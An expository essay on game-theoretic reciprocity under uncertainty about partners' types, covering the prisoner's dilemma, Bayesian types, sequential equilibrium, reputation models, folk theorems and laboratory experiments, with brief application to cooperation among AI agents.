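# Reciprocity and cooperation among AI agents under uncertainty about each other's types

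## What does it mean for cooperation to depend on another agent's type?

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Self-interested agents often cooperate because they expect their partners to reciprocate. That expectation can be wrong, because agents differ in their goals and habits, and an agent usually cannot see which type of partner it has met. Its willingness to cooperate then depends on what it believes about the partner, and often on what it thinks the partner believes about it. Game theorists developed the basic tools for this problem with people, firms and states in mind. The same problem arises among AI agents, which are programs that buy, bargain, schedule or write code for someone and meet other such programs while doing so.

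### The prisoner's dilemma, played in turn

The usual model of the conflict between self-interest and cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and traces the story of two prisoners tempted to confess to the mathematician Albert Tucker. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. A convenient set of payoffs, with the first player's listed first, is this:

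| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. A player can work out that defecting is better from its own payoffs, without knowing anything about the other player.

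Reciprocity requires one player to respond to the other, which is impossible when both move at once. The sequential version of the game keeps the same payoffs but lets the second mover see what the first has done. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two farmers who need each other's help with corn that ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens later declines to help today because he expects nothing back tomorrow ("I shou'd in vain depend upon your gratitude"), and both lose their harvests. In terms of the payoffs above, a selfish second mover defects either way, getting 3 rather than 2 if the first mover has cooperated and 1 rather than 0 if it has defected. The first mover foresees this and defects, because cooperating would give it 0 and defecting gives it 1. Here, though, the first mover has to know what its partner wants and that the partner will act on it.

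This reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction, and it can rule out cooperation even when the game is repeated. Suppose two agents both know they will play ten rounds. In round ten, cooperating can't bring them any later benefit, so they defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. If they don't know the exact number of rounds, the induction can start from an upper limit, as long as both know the limit, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. But if every round has some fixed chance of being followed by another, no round is known in advance to be the last, so the induction can't start. Selfish agents can then sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating, provided the chance of another round is high enough.

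People do not follow the backward induction argument in long games of known length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they play much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. One reason may be that the argument requires so much certainty. Each agent must be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. It must also stay sure despite contrary evidence. Even after a long run of mutual cooperation, it must predict that its partner will defect on the next move. The argument's premises no longer hold if an agent has some doubt about what kind of partner it faces.

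### Types and priors

A natural way to model uncertainty about another agent's type leads to an infinite regress. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, its choice depends on what it expects them to be. It also depends on what it thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, on what it thinks player 2 believes about player 1's expectations, and so on. Writing each layer as a separate probability distribution soon becomes unmanageable. Harsanyi (1967) set out to avoid this regress in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*.

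Harsanyi grouped everything an agent privately knows that bears on the game into the agent's type. In one of his examples, two firms compete, and each firm's type covers its own costs and finances and how much it knows about its rival's. The analyst then imagines that a lottery assigns the types before play begins. Each agent sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. This turns a game whose rules are partly unknown into a game with known rules and some hidden early chance moves, which existing theory could already handle. An agent's prior is the odds it gives to the possible types of others before play begins.

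In the sequential dilemma, a simple lottery can make the second mover reciprocal with probability *p* and selfish otherwise. A reciprocal second mover answers cooperation with cooperation even when defecting would give it a higher payoff.

An agent revises its prior by Bayes' rule, which weights each type by how likely that type was to do what the agent has just observed. Suppose the first mover starts with a probability of 1/4 that its partner is reciprocal, then sees the partner return a third agent's cooperation. A reciprocal type would certainly have done so. Suppose a selfish type would have done so one time in three, perhaps because it knew someone was watching. The two types then have weights of 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 and 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, so the probability that the partner is reciprocal rises to 1/2. This result depends heavily on how often selfish agents return cooperation. The observation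 would prove the partner reciprocal if they never did, but would leave the probability at 1/4 if they always did when watched.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is about what another agent is like or will do, a second-order belief is about what that agent believes, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann is 90 percent confident about which move Bob will make. That is her first-order belief. She also thinks Bob is equally likely to be certain of her move or to give it a probability of only 0.2, which is part of her second-order belief. To judge whether Bob is acting sensibly, she has to know which of his possible moves goes with which of his possible beliefs, so a full second-order belief covers moves and beliefs jointly. Harsanyi's types are useful because each one generates beliefs at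 every level. Once the analyst has specified how likely each of Bob's types is and what each believes, all the higher levels follow.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. If two agents each learn privately that round ten will be the last, both know it, but neither knows that the other does. An agent in round nine may therefore still hope that cooperating will earn it something in round ten, so backward induction does not rule out cooperation then. Harsanyi's lottery also requires common knowledge, because the players must all know its odds, know that the others know them, and so on.

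### Equilibrium when moves reveal types

The basic solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could expect a higher payoff by changing its own strategy alone. This standard is too lax for games with several moves because it tests strategies only along the path that play takes. An agent can plan something absurd for a situation that never arises, and the plan can still influence what others do.

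*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) proposed a stricter test. An agent's strategy must be optimal from every point at which it might have to move, given its beliefs there about what has happened so far, and those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. At points the strategies reach with positive probability, consistency means that beliefs follow Bayes' rule. At other points, Bayes' rule is undefined. For example, if the first mover expects both types of partner to return its cooperation and the partner defects, using the rule to update its beliefs about the partner's type would mean dividing zero by zero.

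Kreps and Wilson dealt with this by supposing that every agent makes every possible move with at least a tiny probability, so that Bayes' rule always applies. Beliefs count as consistent if they are the limit of the beliefs Bayes' rule gives as these probabilities shrink to zero. Suppose a reciprocal partner defects by mistake with probability ε² and a selfish one with probability ε. As ε shrinks, the first mover becomes certain that a partner who defected is selfish. If both types are equally likely to defect by mistake, the first mover keeps its prior. The definition permits either belief, so whether a surprising defection ends cooperation or passes as an accident depends on a judgment about how likely each type is to defect by mistake.

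*Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) describes a three-move game in which cooperation depends on how one player judges the other's type. Player 1 can stop the game, for 2 each, or pass. Player 2 can then stop it, for 1 each, or pass back. Player 1 then chooses between 0 each and 3 each. If the players expect each other to choose rationally, both pass and they get 3 each. But if player 2 would take the first pass as a sign that player 1 is irrational and likely to choose 0, player 2 would stop the game for 1. Player 1 foresees this and stops the game at the start for 2. Both players lose the higher payoff because of how player 2 would interpret a move that player 1 never makes. Kreps and Wilson's definition of sequential equilibrium excludes this outcome because it treats a surprising move as a slip by a player who will still choose well afterwards. Dilmé's variant allows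 it because the same move reveals a "behavioral type", a player who follows a fixed strategy regardless of payoff.

Dilmé's reading is often the more natural one for agents that are unsure of each other's types, since an unexpected move may well be the best evidence they get.

### Reciprocity as a strategy and as a preference

Two agents can both return cooperation for different reasons. One may do so out of self-interest. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. A wholly selfish agent can follow tit-for-tat when it expects many more rounds, because defecting now would lose it cooperation later. If the same agent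 moves second in a single round, it will defect and take the payoff of 3.

The other agent returns cooperation because it values doing so. Suppose it values repaying a partner who has cooperated at *v*. Cooperating then brings it 2 + *v*, and defecting brings 3, so it reciprocates if *v* is above 1, even in a single round that nobody else will hear about. After a defection it has nothing to repay, so it defects. In more elaborate versions of this idea, *v* depends on how kind the agent judges the first mover to have been. Hume's farmers have no such preference. The one who speaks admits that he has no kindness for his neighbour and believes that his neighbour has as little for him.

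An agent counts as a reciprocal type only if it reciprocates even when defecting would give it a higher payoff. This includes an agent that prefers to reciprocate and a program that runs tit-for-tat whatever the payoffs, but not a selfish agent that follows tit-for-tat only while doing so benefits it. In a long game with no foreseeable end, an observer could hardly tell these agents apart. Their behavior diverges when the end comes into view, which is also when the difference matters most to the partner.

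### What the type of an AI agent could be

Harsanyi's firms had hidden costs. What an AI agent has hidden is less obvious, and there are at least four candidates.

An AI agent's type can include its trained dispositions. Training may leave a model with a tendency to return favours, or to exploit partners who offer them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider agents produced by the same learning algorithm from the same or similar data. Such agents probably share many dispositions, and an agent that knows this can learn something about one partner by watching another. Harsanyi's lottery allows for this correlation because it does not require types to be independent.

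An agent's type can depend as much on its instructions as on its training. An operator can tell a model to bargain hard in one deployment and to share gains in the next, so recognising the model is not enough to know the agent's type.

An agent's instructions reflect the goals of whoever deployed it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expect that machine agents will often act on behalf of particular humans, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may run copies of the same software. Those copies would share their dispositions but have different goals. Even small differences in goals can lead to bad outcomes. In one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker half. Both care almost entirely about the service's quality, but each gets a small bonus for supplying the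 lower-quality half. Each therefore wants to supply slightly lower quality than the other, and the only equilibrium is the lowest quality available.

The last candidate is the agent's decision procedure, the way it turns beliefs and goals into a choice. Suppose two agents have identical payoffs, and each plays a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself. One reasons that its choice cannot cause the copy to do anything, and defects. The other treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, and cooperates. Philosophers call the first approach causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory, and have disagreed about which is right for more than fifty years. A partner that knew only an agent's goals could not tell which kind it was facing.

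These candidates overlap, and a partner deciding whether to cooperate needs to know only how they jointly affect what the agent will do. Harsanyi's simplifying assumption that each player observes its own type may fit AI agents badly, because a trained system may predict poorly how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

### A selfish agent and a partner of unknown type

Suppose a selfish first mover plays a single round of the sequential game with a partner who is reciprocal with probability *p* and selfish otherwise. If the first mover cooperates, it gets 2 from a reciprocal partner and 0 from a selfish one, so its expected payoff is 2*p*. If it defects, both types defect in reply, so it gets 1. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as defecting when *p* is at least one half.

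The first mover in the earlier example, with its prior of 1/4, would expect a payoff of 0.5 from cooperating and would defect. After it watches the partner return someone else's cooperation, its belief rises to exactly 1/2. The two options are then equally good, and any further evidence that the partner reciprocates would make it cooperate. The first mover is selfish throughout, and only its belief about the partner has changed.

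The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. If the first mover gets *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both defect and *S* when it alone cooperates, the threshold is (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*). If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold falls to one in ten. The first mover doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*, only one on the correct side of the threshold. When the threshold is one half, an agent that estimates *p* at 0.9 when the true value is 0.6 still makes the right choice, while one that estimates it at 0.45 when the true value is 0.55 makes the wrong one.

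The example took three things for granted. The first was the value of *p*, which it gave without explaining its source. Harsanyi's players know this probability because his model assigns types by a lottery with known odds, but two AI agents from different developers, meeting for the first time, have no such lottery.

It also did not specify whether the partner knows *p*. A selfish partner has no use for this information in a single round, but over many rounds, a partner that knows the other agent is still unsure of its type may find it worthwhile to act like a reciprocal type for a while. Economists showed in 1982 that even a small doubt about a partner's type can support cooperation through most of a long game.

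The example also leaves open why the reciprocal type reciprocates. If it runs a fixed program, *p* is a fact about the partner that the first mover can rely on. But if it repays only what it regards as kindness, it may see cooperation motivated by a *p* of 0.9 as a good bet rather than a kindness, and not repay it. The chance that the partner reciprocates would then depend on what it thinks the first mover believed.

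## Why would a selfish agent cooperate with one that might reciprocate?

A selfish agent can profit from passing as a reciprocal one, as long as enough rounds remain. Suppose two agents play the sequential game twice, with the same payoffs as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one exploits the other. The first mover thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its partner is reciprocal. In a single round, that is below the threshold of one half for cooperating, so the first mover would defect and both would get 1.

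With two rounds, a selfish partner has a reason to return cooperation in the first. If this convinced the first mover that its partner was reciprocal, the first mover would cooperate again, and the partner could then defect. The partner would earn 2 + 3 = 5, compared with 3 + 1 = 4 for defecting immediately. But if selfish partners always cooperated in round one, the first mover would learn nothing from it. It would still put the probability that its partner is reciprocal at 0.3, and would defect in round two.

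In equilibrium, the selfish partner returns cooperation in round one with probability 3/7. This is just rare enough that seeing cooperation raises the first mover's belief that its partner is a reciprocator to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 1/2. The first mover is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in round two, and it cooperates half the time, which makes the selfish partner indifferent in round one. The first mover expects a total of 2.2 over the two rounds if it opens with cooperation and 2 if it defects twice, so it cooperates with a partner it would have refused in a single round.

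Adding the second round lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4, and with these payoffs each further round halves it again. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, solve a ten-round game of this kind. Under their method, with the payoffs used here and a prior of 0.1, both agents cooperate with certainty until four rounds remain. From then on a selfish partner returns cooperation with probability 7/9, then 3/7, then 1/3, and in the last round not at all. Each time it cooperates, its reputation rises, from 0.1 to 1/8, then 1/4, then 1/2. In a ten-round game, a prior of just over one in a thousand is enough for the first mover to start by cooperating.

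### The 1982 model and its proof

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved that small doubts have this effect even when both players move at once. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *a* > 1, and the cooperator gets *b* < 0. *a* + *b* must be less than 2, so that taking turns exploiting each other is worse for the players than cooperating. (Subtracting 1 from each of the earlier payoffs gives *a* = 2 and *b* = −1.) The players meet for a known number of rounds and add up their payoffs without discounting.

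One selfish player assigns a small probability δ to its partner being able to play only tit-for-tat, and otherwise expects the partner to be selfish too. Play near the end of this game is so complex that Kreps and colleagues do not fully describe an equilibrium, but instead prove properties that every sequential equilibrium must have.

A tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move. If a selfish partner does anything else, both players know that it is selfish. By backward induction, both then defect in every remaining round and get 0. So when the uncertain player has just defected, a selfish partner defects in reply, because cooperating would lower its payoff in that round and reveal that it is selfish.

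Suppose *n* rounds remain, the partner's reputation for being a tit-for-tat player is *q*, and the uncertain player cooperated in the last round. To secure a minimum expected payoff, the uncertain player could cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. Against a tit-for-tat player, it earns *n*. Against a selfish partner, at worst it is exploited for one round and earns *b*. Its expected payoff is therefore at least *qn* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which is more than *qn* + *b*.

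If the uncertain player defected in the previous round, it can recover by cooperating once. It gets *b* in that round, because either kind of partner will defect. It is then back in the position just described with one round fewer, so it can secure *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.

A selfish partner can secure almost as much as the uncertain player by playing tit-for-tat itself. Tit-for-tat never falls more than *a* − *b* behind its opponent, because an opponent that has exploited it once must accept being exploited in return before it can do so again. The selfish partner can therefore secure at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*, which is *a* − *b* less than the uncertain player can secure.

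Now suppose the uncertain player has just cooperated, and the selfish partner considers defecting. Defecting gives it at most *a* now and 0 afterwards. Cooperating gives it at least *b* now and at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* afterwards. Cooperating is better if

*b* + *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* > *a*, which is the same as *n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

While this holds, a selfish partner behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player. The uncertain player learns nothing from watching it, so *q* stays at its starting value of δ. The selfish partner therefore imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ rounds remain.

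With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 7.2/0.1 = 72 rounds. This number does not depend on the length of the game, so the selfish partner imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 28 rounds of a 100-round game and at least the first 9,928 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

The uncertain player might still defect early on, even though its partner is playing tit-for-tat. But each such defection lowers its payoff, so it can't do this often. For the same numbers, by the proof, it makes fewer than 82 early defections. Each draws one defection in reply, so fewer than 236 rounds in the whole game can contain a defection. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another is better for both of them, neither defects while more than 73 rounds remain.

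Kreps and colleagues point out that these bounds are loose. When δ = 1, the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat and the other player should defect only in the last round, but the formula allows defection in the last ten. The turn-taking game suggests a similar gap. With *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 82 rounds, but in the exact solution to the turn-taking game, cooperation is at risk only in the last four.

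The proof requires that the partner's selfishness not be common knowledge, but according to the paper, cooperation can survive even when both players privately know the partner is selfish.

### A partner that might enjoy cooperating

Tit-for-tat is a slightly awkward type to imagine. Its move always depends on the previous round, so no set of single-round payoffs, simply added up, would lead an agent to follow it in every situation. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a second model in which the unusual type has different preferences. It enjoys cooperating with a cooperator, so its temptation payoff *a* is below 1, but it still dislikes cooperating alone.

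This change weakens the result considerably. Suppose everyone knows that one player is selfish, and the only doubt is whether the other enjoys mutual cooperation. The selfish player will defect in the last round. The other player foresees this and also defects, even if it enjoys mutual cooperation, because cooperating would earn it only *b*. Backward induction then rules out cooperation in all the earlier rounds.

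If each player is unsure whether the other is selfish, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Either player would take a single defection as proof that the other is selfish, and would stop cooperating. But the game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. Even two players who know they both enjoy cooperating will do so only if each expects the other to cooperate, because each would rather defect than be the only one cooperating. Kreps and colleagues suggest that players might settle on the cooperative equilibrium because it is better for both, though the model doesn't guarantee this.

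Part of this difficulty arises because the agents move at the same time. If they move in turn, a second mover that enjoys mutual cooperation can see that the first mover has cooperated, and can return the cooperation whatever else it believes about the first mover, even in the last round. Uncertainty about the second mover alone can then be enough to support cooperation, as in the two-round example.

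A wide spread of tastes can also reduce the number of equilibria. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) describes each player by a number α, the lowest probability of the other player cooperating at which this player is willing to cooperate. Players with α below 0 always cooperate, players with α above 1 always defect, and those in between are conditional cooperators. In a single round, players with α below some cutoff α\* cooperate. In equilibrium, α\* must equal the share of players below it, because that share is the chance of meeting a cooperator. If α is spread evenly between −1/2 and 3/2, the only solution is α\* = 1/2, and half the players cooperate. There is only one equilibrium because enough players will cooperate or defect whatever they expect, whereas two conditional cooperators who knew each other's α could have one equilibrium of mutual cooperation and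 another of mutual defection.

Andreoni and Samuelson then had the players meet twice, holding the total stakes fixed and varying how much of them fell in each round. When first-round stakes are low, a player risks little by showing willingness to cooperate, but a player also gives up little by faking willingness and then defecting when more is at stake. In their model, players earn most when the second round is worth one and a half to two times as much as the first, and their experiment confirmed that starting small is best.

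### The choice of type decides the outcome

In the first 1982 model, the players cooperate because the type they consider possible is tit-for-tat. A different possible type could lead them to behave differently. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, worked out the range of outcomes that different types can produce.

Suppose each agent thinks there is a small chance ε that the other is committed to a certain pattern of play, meaning that it follows the pattern until either agent departs from it, then defects for good. The pattern can be any that gives both agents more than mutual defection would. A selfish agent that departs from it gains something once and then gets the payoff of mutual defection. If it keeps to the pattern, it may lose something once, but with probability ε it gets the better payoff in every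 remaining round. Keeping to the pattern is therefore worthwhile even for a tiny ε, if enough rounds are left. So both agents follow it for most of the game, although both are almost certainly selfish.

The right sort of doubt about types supports unfair patterns as well as equal sharing. Suppose one agent cooperates in every round and the other in only three rounds out of four. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, the first agent averages 1.5 and the second 2.25. Doubt can support this arrangement because both agents do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

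A second theorem, with more elaborate types, covers any outcome that gives each of two players more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. This adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent can always secure the payoff of mutual defection by defecting, but it can add a lot in other games. Fudenberg and Maskin conclude that by varying the unusual type, while keeping its probability as small as they like, they can reproduce the whole range of equilibria possible in an infinitely repeated game.

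This takes away much of the theory's predictive power. If we know only that agents have a little doubt about each other, and not which types they consider likely, we can predict almost nothing about what they will do. Fudenberg and Maskin see some use in this, because one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking whether the type behind it is plausible. The agents' expectations also have to match. If one AI agent hopes that its partner plays tit-for-tat, while the partner expects to meet agents that tolerate the unfair pattern, none of these equilibria describes what they will do.

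### Changing what people believe about their partners

People come to an experiment with beliefs about what others are like, and an experimenter can change them. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did so by sometimes replacing the human partner with a computer that played tit-for-tat. One group, the Partners, played 20 games of ten rounds. Two more groups did the same, but the partner had a 50 percent chance of being the computer in one group and a 0.1 percent chance in the other. The last group, the Strangers, played 200 single rounds and so could not build a reputation with anyone. Subjects who might be facing the computer had to judge what their partner was from how it played, much as AI agents do when developers train them among unidentified co-players.

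*Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reviews the results. In almost every round, cooperation was highest in the group with a 50 percent chance of meeting the computer and lowest among the Strangers. Cooperation in the group with a 0.1 percent chance did not differ significantly from cooperation among the Partners. By the end of the session, more than 60 percent of the subjects in each of the ten-round groups cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50 percent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 percent in the last.

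This is roughly the time path that the reputation model predicts, and the effect of the computer is also in the predicted direction. The result does not test the 1982 bound, because the games were too short for the bound to rule out any outcome. With its payoffs rescaled to the form of that model, the experiment had *a* ≈ 2.67 and *b* ≈ −1.33. Even with δ = 0.5, the bound is about 23 rounds, more than twice the length of the games.

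The Strangers' behavior was harder to explain, because they had no reputation to protect. Andreoni and Miller found that they still cooperated steadily, even after 200 rounds. They concluded that a significant number of people are "altruistic types", and that the reputations people build are "well-deserved". This supports the model's starting point, because it means that a selfish player has real altruists to imitate. It also makes the rest of the evidence harder to interpret, since a person who cooperates early in a ten-round game may be an altruist or a selfish player imitating one.

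Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) tried to separate the effects of altruism and reputation building by comparing 20 single rounds with two games of ten rounds. Cooperation in the ten-round games began above 50 percent and ended below it, but was always higher than in the single rounds. Even there, it was clearly above zero. They concluded that neither altruism nor reputation building alone could explain their observations. Selfish players who cooperate only to build a reputation would not cooperate in single rounds, and the altruism model could not account for play in the ten-round games.

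### What happens when players see each other's records

If players cooperate because their partner might be playing tit-for-tat, they should stop once the partner's past behavior shows otherwise. Cox and colleagues tested this with 264 students at Ohio State University, who played the sequential game with Andreoni and Miller's payoffs. Each student played five ten-round games against different opponents, then five more against new ones. Before the second set, the experimenters revealed some of the records from the first. The students had not known this would happen, so they had no reason to cooperate in the first set just to improve their records.

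In all sessions, second movers saw the first movers' records. In half of the sessions, first movers also saw the second movers' records, so comparing the two halves isolates the effect of showing first movers those records. A second mover who had cooperated for most of a game and then defected until the end could not be a strict tit-for-tat player. Under the 1982 model, a first mover who saw such a record should have expected defection from the first round on.

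Cooperation showed no sign of the predicted fall when players could see their partners' records. First movers cooperated 60.9 percent of the time with records visible and 53.4 percent without them. Second movers were willing to return cooperation 73.1 percent of the time with records visible and 67.5 percent without them. The two groups had behaved almost identically in the first five games. The increases are uncertain, with two-sided *p*-values of 0.126 and 0.141.

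Averages are a weak test here because many of the records looked cooperative, so a first mover who saw one could still hope that the partner would reciprocate. The behavior of individual second movers is a better test. Among those whose records the first movers saw, 38 had mostly either defected at the first opportunity or cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game. The 1982 model implies that all 38 should have turned to defection once their partners knew this, but only 10 did. In the sessions where first movers couldn't see the records, 11 of 37 such second movers turned to defection, so revealing the records made hardly any difference.

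Cox and colleagues explain their results with a simpler kind of player, who follows tit-for-tat up to some round and then always defects. This player picks the round by guessing how long the partner will hold out, without thinking further about what the partner believes. A record of cooperation until round eight is good news for such a player, because it suggests seven more rounds of profitable cooperation with this partner too. So the experiment counts strongly against a model in which every partner is either selfish and fully rational or a tit-for-tat player for life. It counts much less against the broader idea that people cooperate because of what they believe about their partner's type, since they may have had a different type in mind.

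### How cooperation changes with experience

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether people learn to defect. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that they do. Their subjects played 25 games of ten rounds, and the average round in which they intended to first defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. Andreoni and Miller had found the opposite. Among their Partners, and in the group with a 50 percent chance of meeting the computer, the average first defection came before round two in the first game and after round five in the last.

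*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyses data from five experiments with 340 subjects and reports a new one. In all of them, people gradually learned to use threshold strategies, which cooperate conditionally until a certain round and then always defect. This learning has two opposing effects on cooperation. People defect less in early rounds as they stop switching back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but once they have settled on a threshold, they slowly move it to an earlier round. Whether cooperation seems to grow or unravel depends on which effect is stronger at the time, which varies with the payoffs and the number of rounds.

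The unravelling can be very slow. In the condition most favourable to cooperation, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved only about one round earlier every ten games. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated much longer play. In the favourable conditions, the simulated subjects still cooperated a fair amount after a great many games, though cooperation kept declining.

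A 2017 study by Andrew Mao and others came closest to observing long-run behaviour directly. Over twenty weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, the first defection came earlier in the games as the experiment went on, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, even though this significantly lowered their payoffs. These players nearly fit the definition of a reciprocal type, and selfish players who met them often enough had good reason to keep cooperating for a while.

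Embrey and colleagues also looked at why longer games produce more cooperation. A common explanation is that people find it hard to reason backward through many rounds. Another is that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable, while the loss from being exploited at the start stays the same. They measure this value by how likely a player must think the other is to cooperate conditionally, rather than always defect, for conditional cooperation to be worthwhile. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0 and simultaneous moves, this probability is 1/(*T* − 1) in a game of *T* rounds, which is one third for four rounds and one ninth for ten. When the experimenters changed the number of rounds but adjusted the payoffs to keep this probability constant, cooperation in the first round stayed about the same. That favours the second explanation and fits the central idea of the reputation models, that a longer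 future lets people cooperate on weaker evidence about their partner.

### What people believe while they play

Most of these studies inferred beliefs from behavior, but Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects to state them. Of the 302 subjects, 158 played games of exactly eight rounds, and the others played games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. After four games, the researchers began asking subjects in every round how likely the other player was to cooperate.

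Subjects' estimates were fairly accurate on average and changed with the evidence. Subjects who had cooperated in the first round while their partner defected lowered their estimate of the chance that the partner would cooperate by more than 40 percentage points. Subjects also took the approaching end of the game into account. After seven rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in the next round below 60 percent in the eight-round game and above 95 percent in the game of uncertain length.

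Individual estimates were much rougher. In the later eight-round games, Aoyagi and colleagues found that 73 percent of first-round estimates fell in the correct third of the scale, but only 7 percent came within five percentage points of the true rate. A rough estimate is often good enough if it falls on the right side of the threshold. Near the end of the eight-round game, however, small errors mattered. Subjects were slightly too optimistic about how long others would keep cooperating. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, about 80 percent of them would cooperate more than was in their interest if they chose the best strategy given their beliefs. This optimism explains much of why cooperation unravels so slowly.

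Their subjects also held widely different beliefs, and for the most part each chose a strategy that made sense given those beliefs. *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024) found much the same in games with no fixed end. Its 394 students chose among ten strategies and estimated how many others would choose each. Their beliefs strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience. A further analysis of the data, *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026), shows that many of them began with little idea of what others would do. In the first game, 187 held beliefs close to uniform, as if every strategy were equally likely, and by the twenty-fifth game 113 did. So people do seem to respond sensibly to their beliefs about others, but they do not begin with the shared and correct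 prior that the 1982 model gives its players.

The experiments support the theory's account of incentives. People cooperate more when they think their partner is more likely to reciprocate, they need less evidence of this when more rounds remain, and most of them stop cooperating near the end. The experiments contradict the assumption that every partner is either selfish or plays tit-for-tat, and the prediction that cooperation ends once a partner's selfishness is known. They provide less evidence about second-order beliefs. In the 1982 model, a selfish partner imitates tit-for-tat because it knows how uncertain the other player is, but Aoyagi and colleagues asked subjects only what they expected the other player to do, not what they thought the other player expected of them.

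## How do beliefs matter when agents want to repay kindness?

The selfish agents in the reputation models care about others' beliefs only because those beliefs help predict what others will do. An agent that wants to repay kindness also cares because it has to judge whether its partner meant well, which depends on what the partner expected to happen.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, illustrate how kindness depends on beliefs with a game in which player 1 can either settle for an outcome worth 1 to player 2 or hand player 2 the next move. Player 2 then has one option worth 2 to itself and another worth less than 1. Handing over the move is kind if player 1 expects player 2 to choose the option worth 2, and unkind if player 1 expects it to choose the other. Player 2 sees the move but not the expectation behind it, so it needs a second-order belief,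 which is a belief about what player 1 thought player 2 would do. It also has to consider what else player 1 could have done, because handing over the move would be neither kind nor unkind if it were player 1's only option.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In an ordinary game, each outcome has a fixed payoff for each player, and beliefs affect only which outcome a player expects. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's payoff can also depend on its beliefs. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) uses their framework to model reciprocity. It adds to each player's material payoff, such as money, a term that rewards answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. In what Rabin called a fairness equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and its beliefs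 about the other's strategy and beliefs are correct.

One of his examples shows why payoffs must depend on beliefs as well as choices. An opera lover and a boxing fan would like to spend the evening together, but they must choose separately where to go. Suppose the opera lover expects the boxing fan to choose boxing, and thinks the boxing fan expects to meet there. The boxing fan is then doing no harm, and the opera lover does best to go to the boxing. Suppose instead that the opera lover still expects the boxing fan to choose boxing, but thinks the boxing fan expects them to end up apart. The boxing fan now seems to be giving up a shared evening out of spite, and if the stakes are low enough, the opera lover would rather go to the opera and spoil the evening in return. Because the boxing fan chooses boxing in both cases, no fixed payoff for each pair of choices could produce both preferences.

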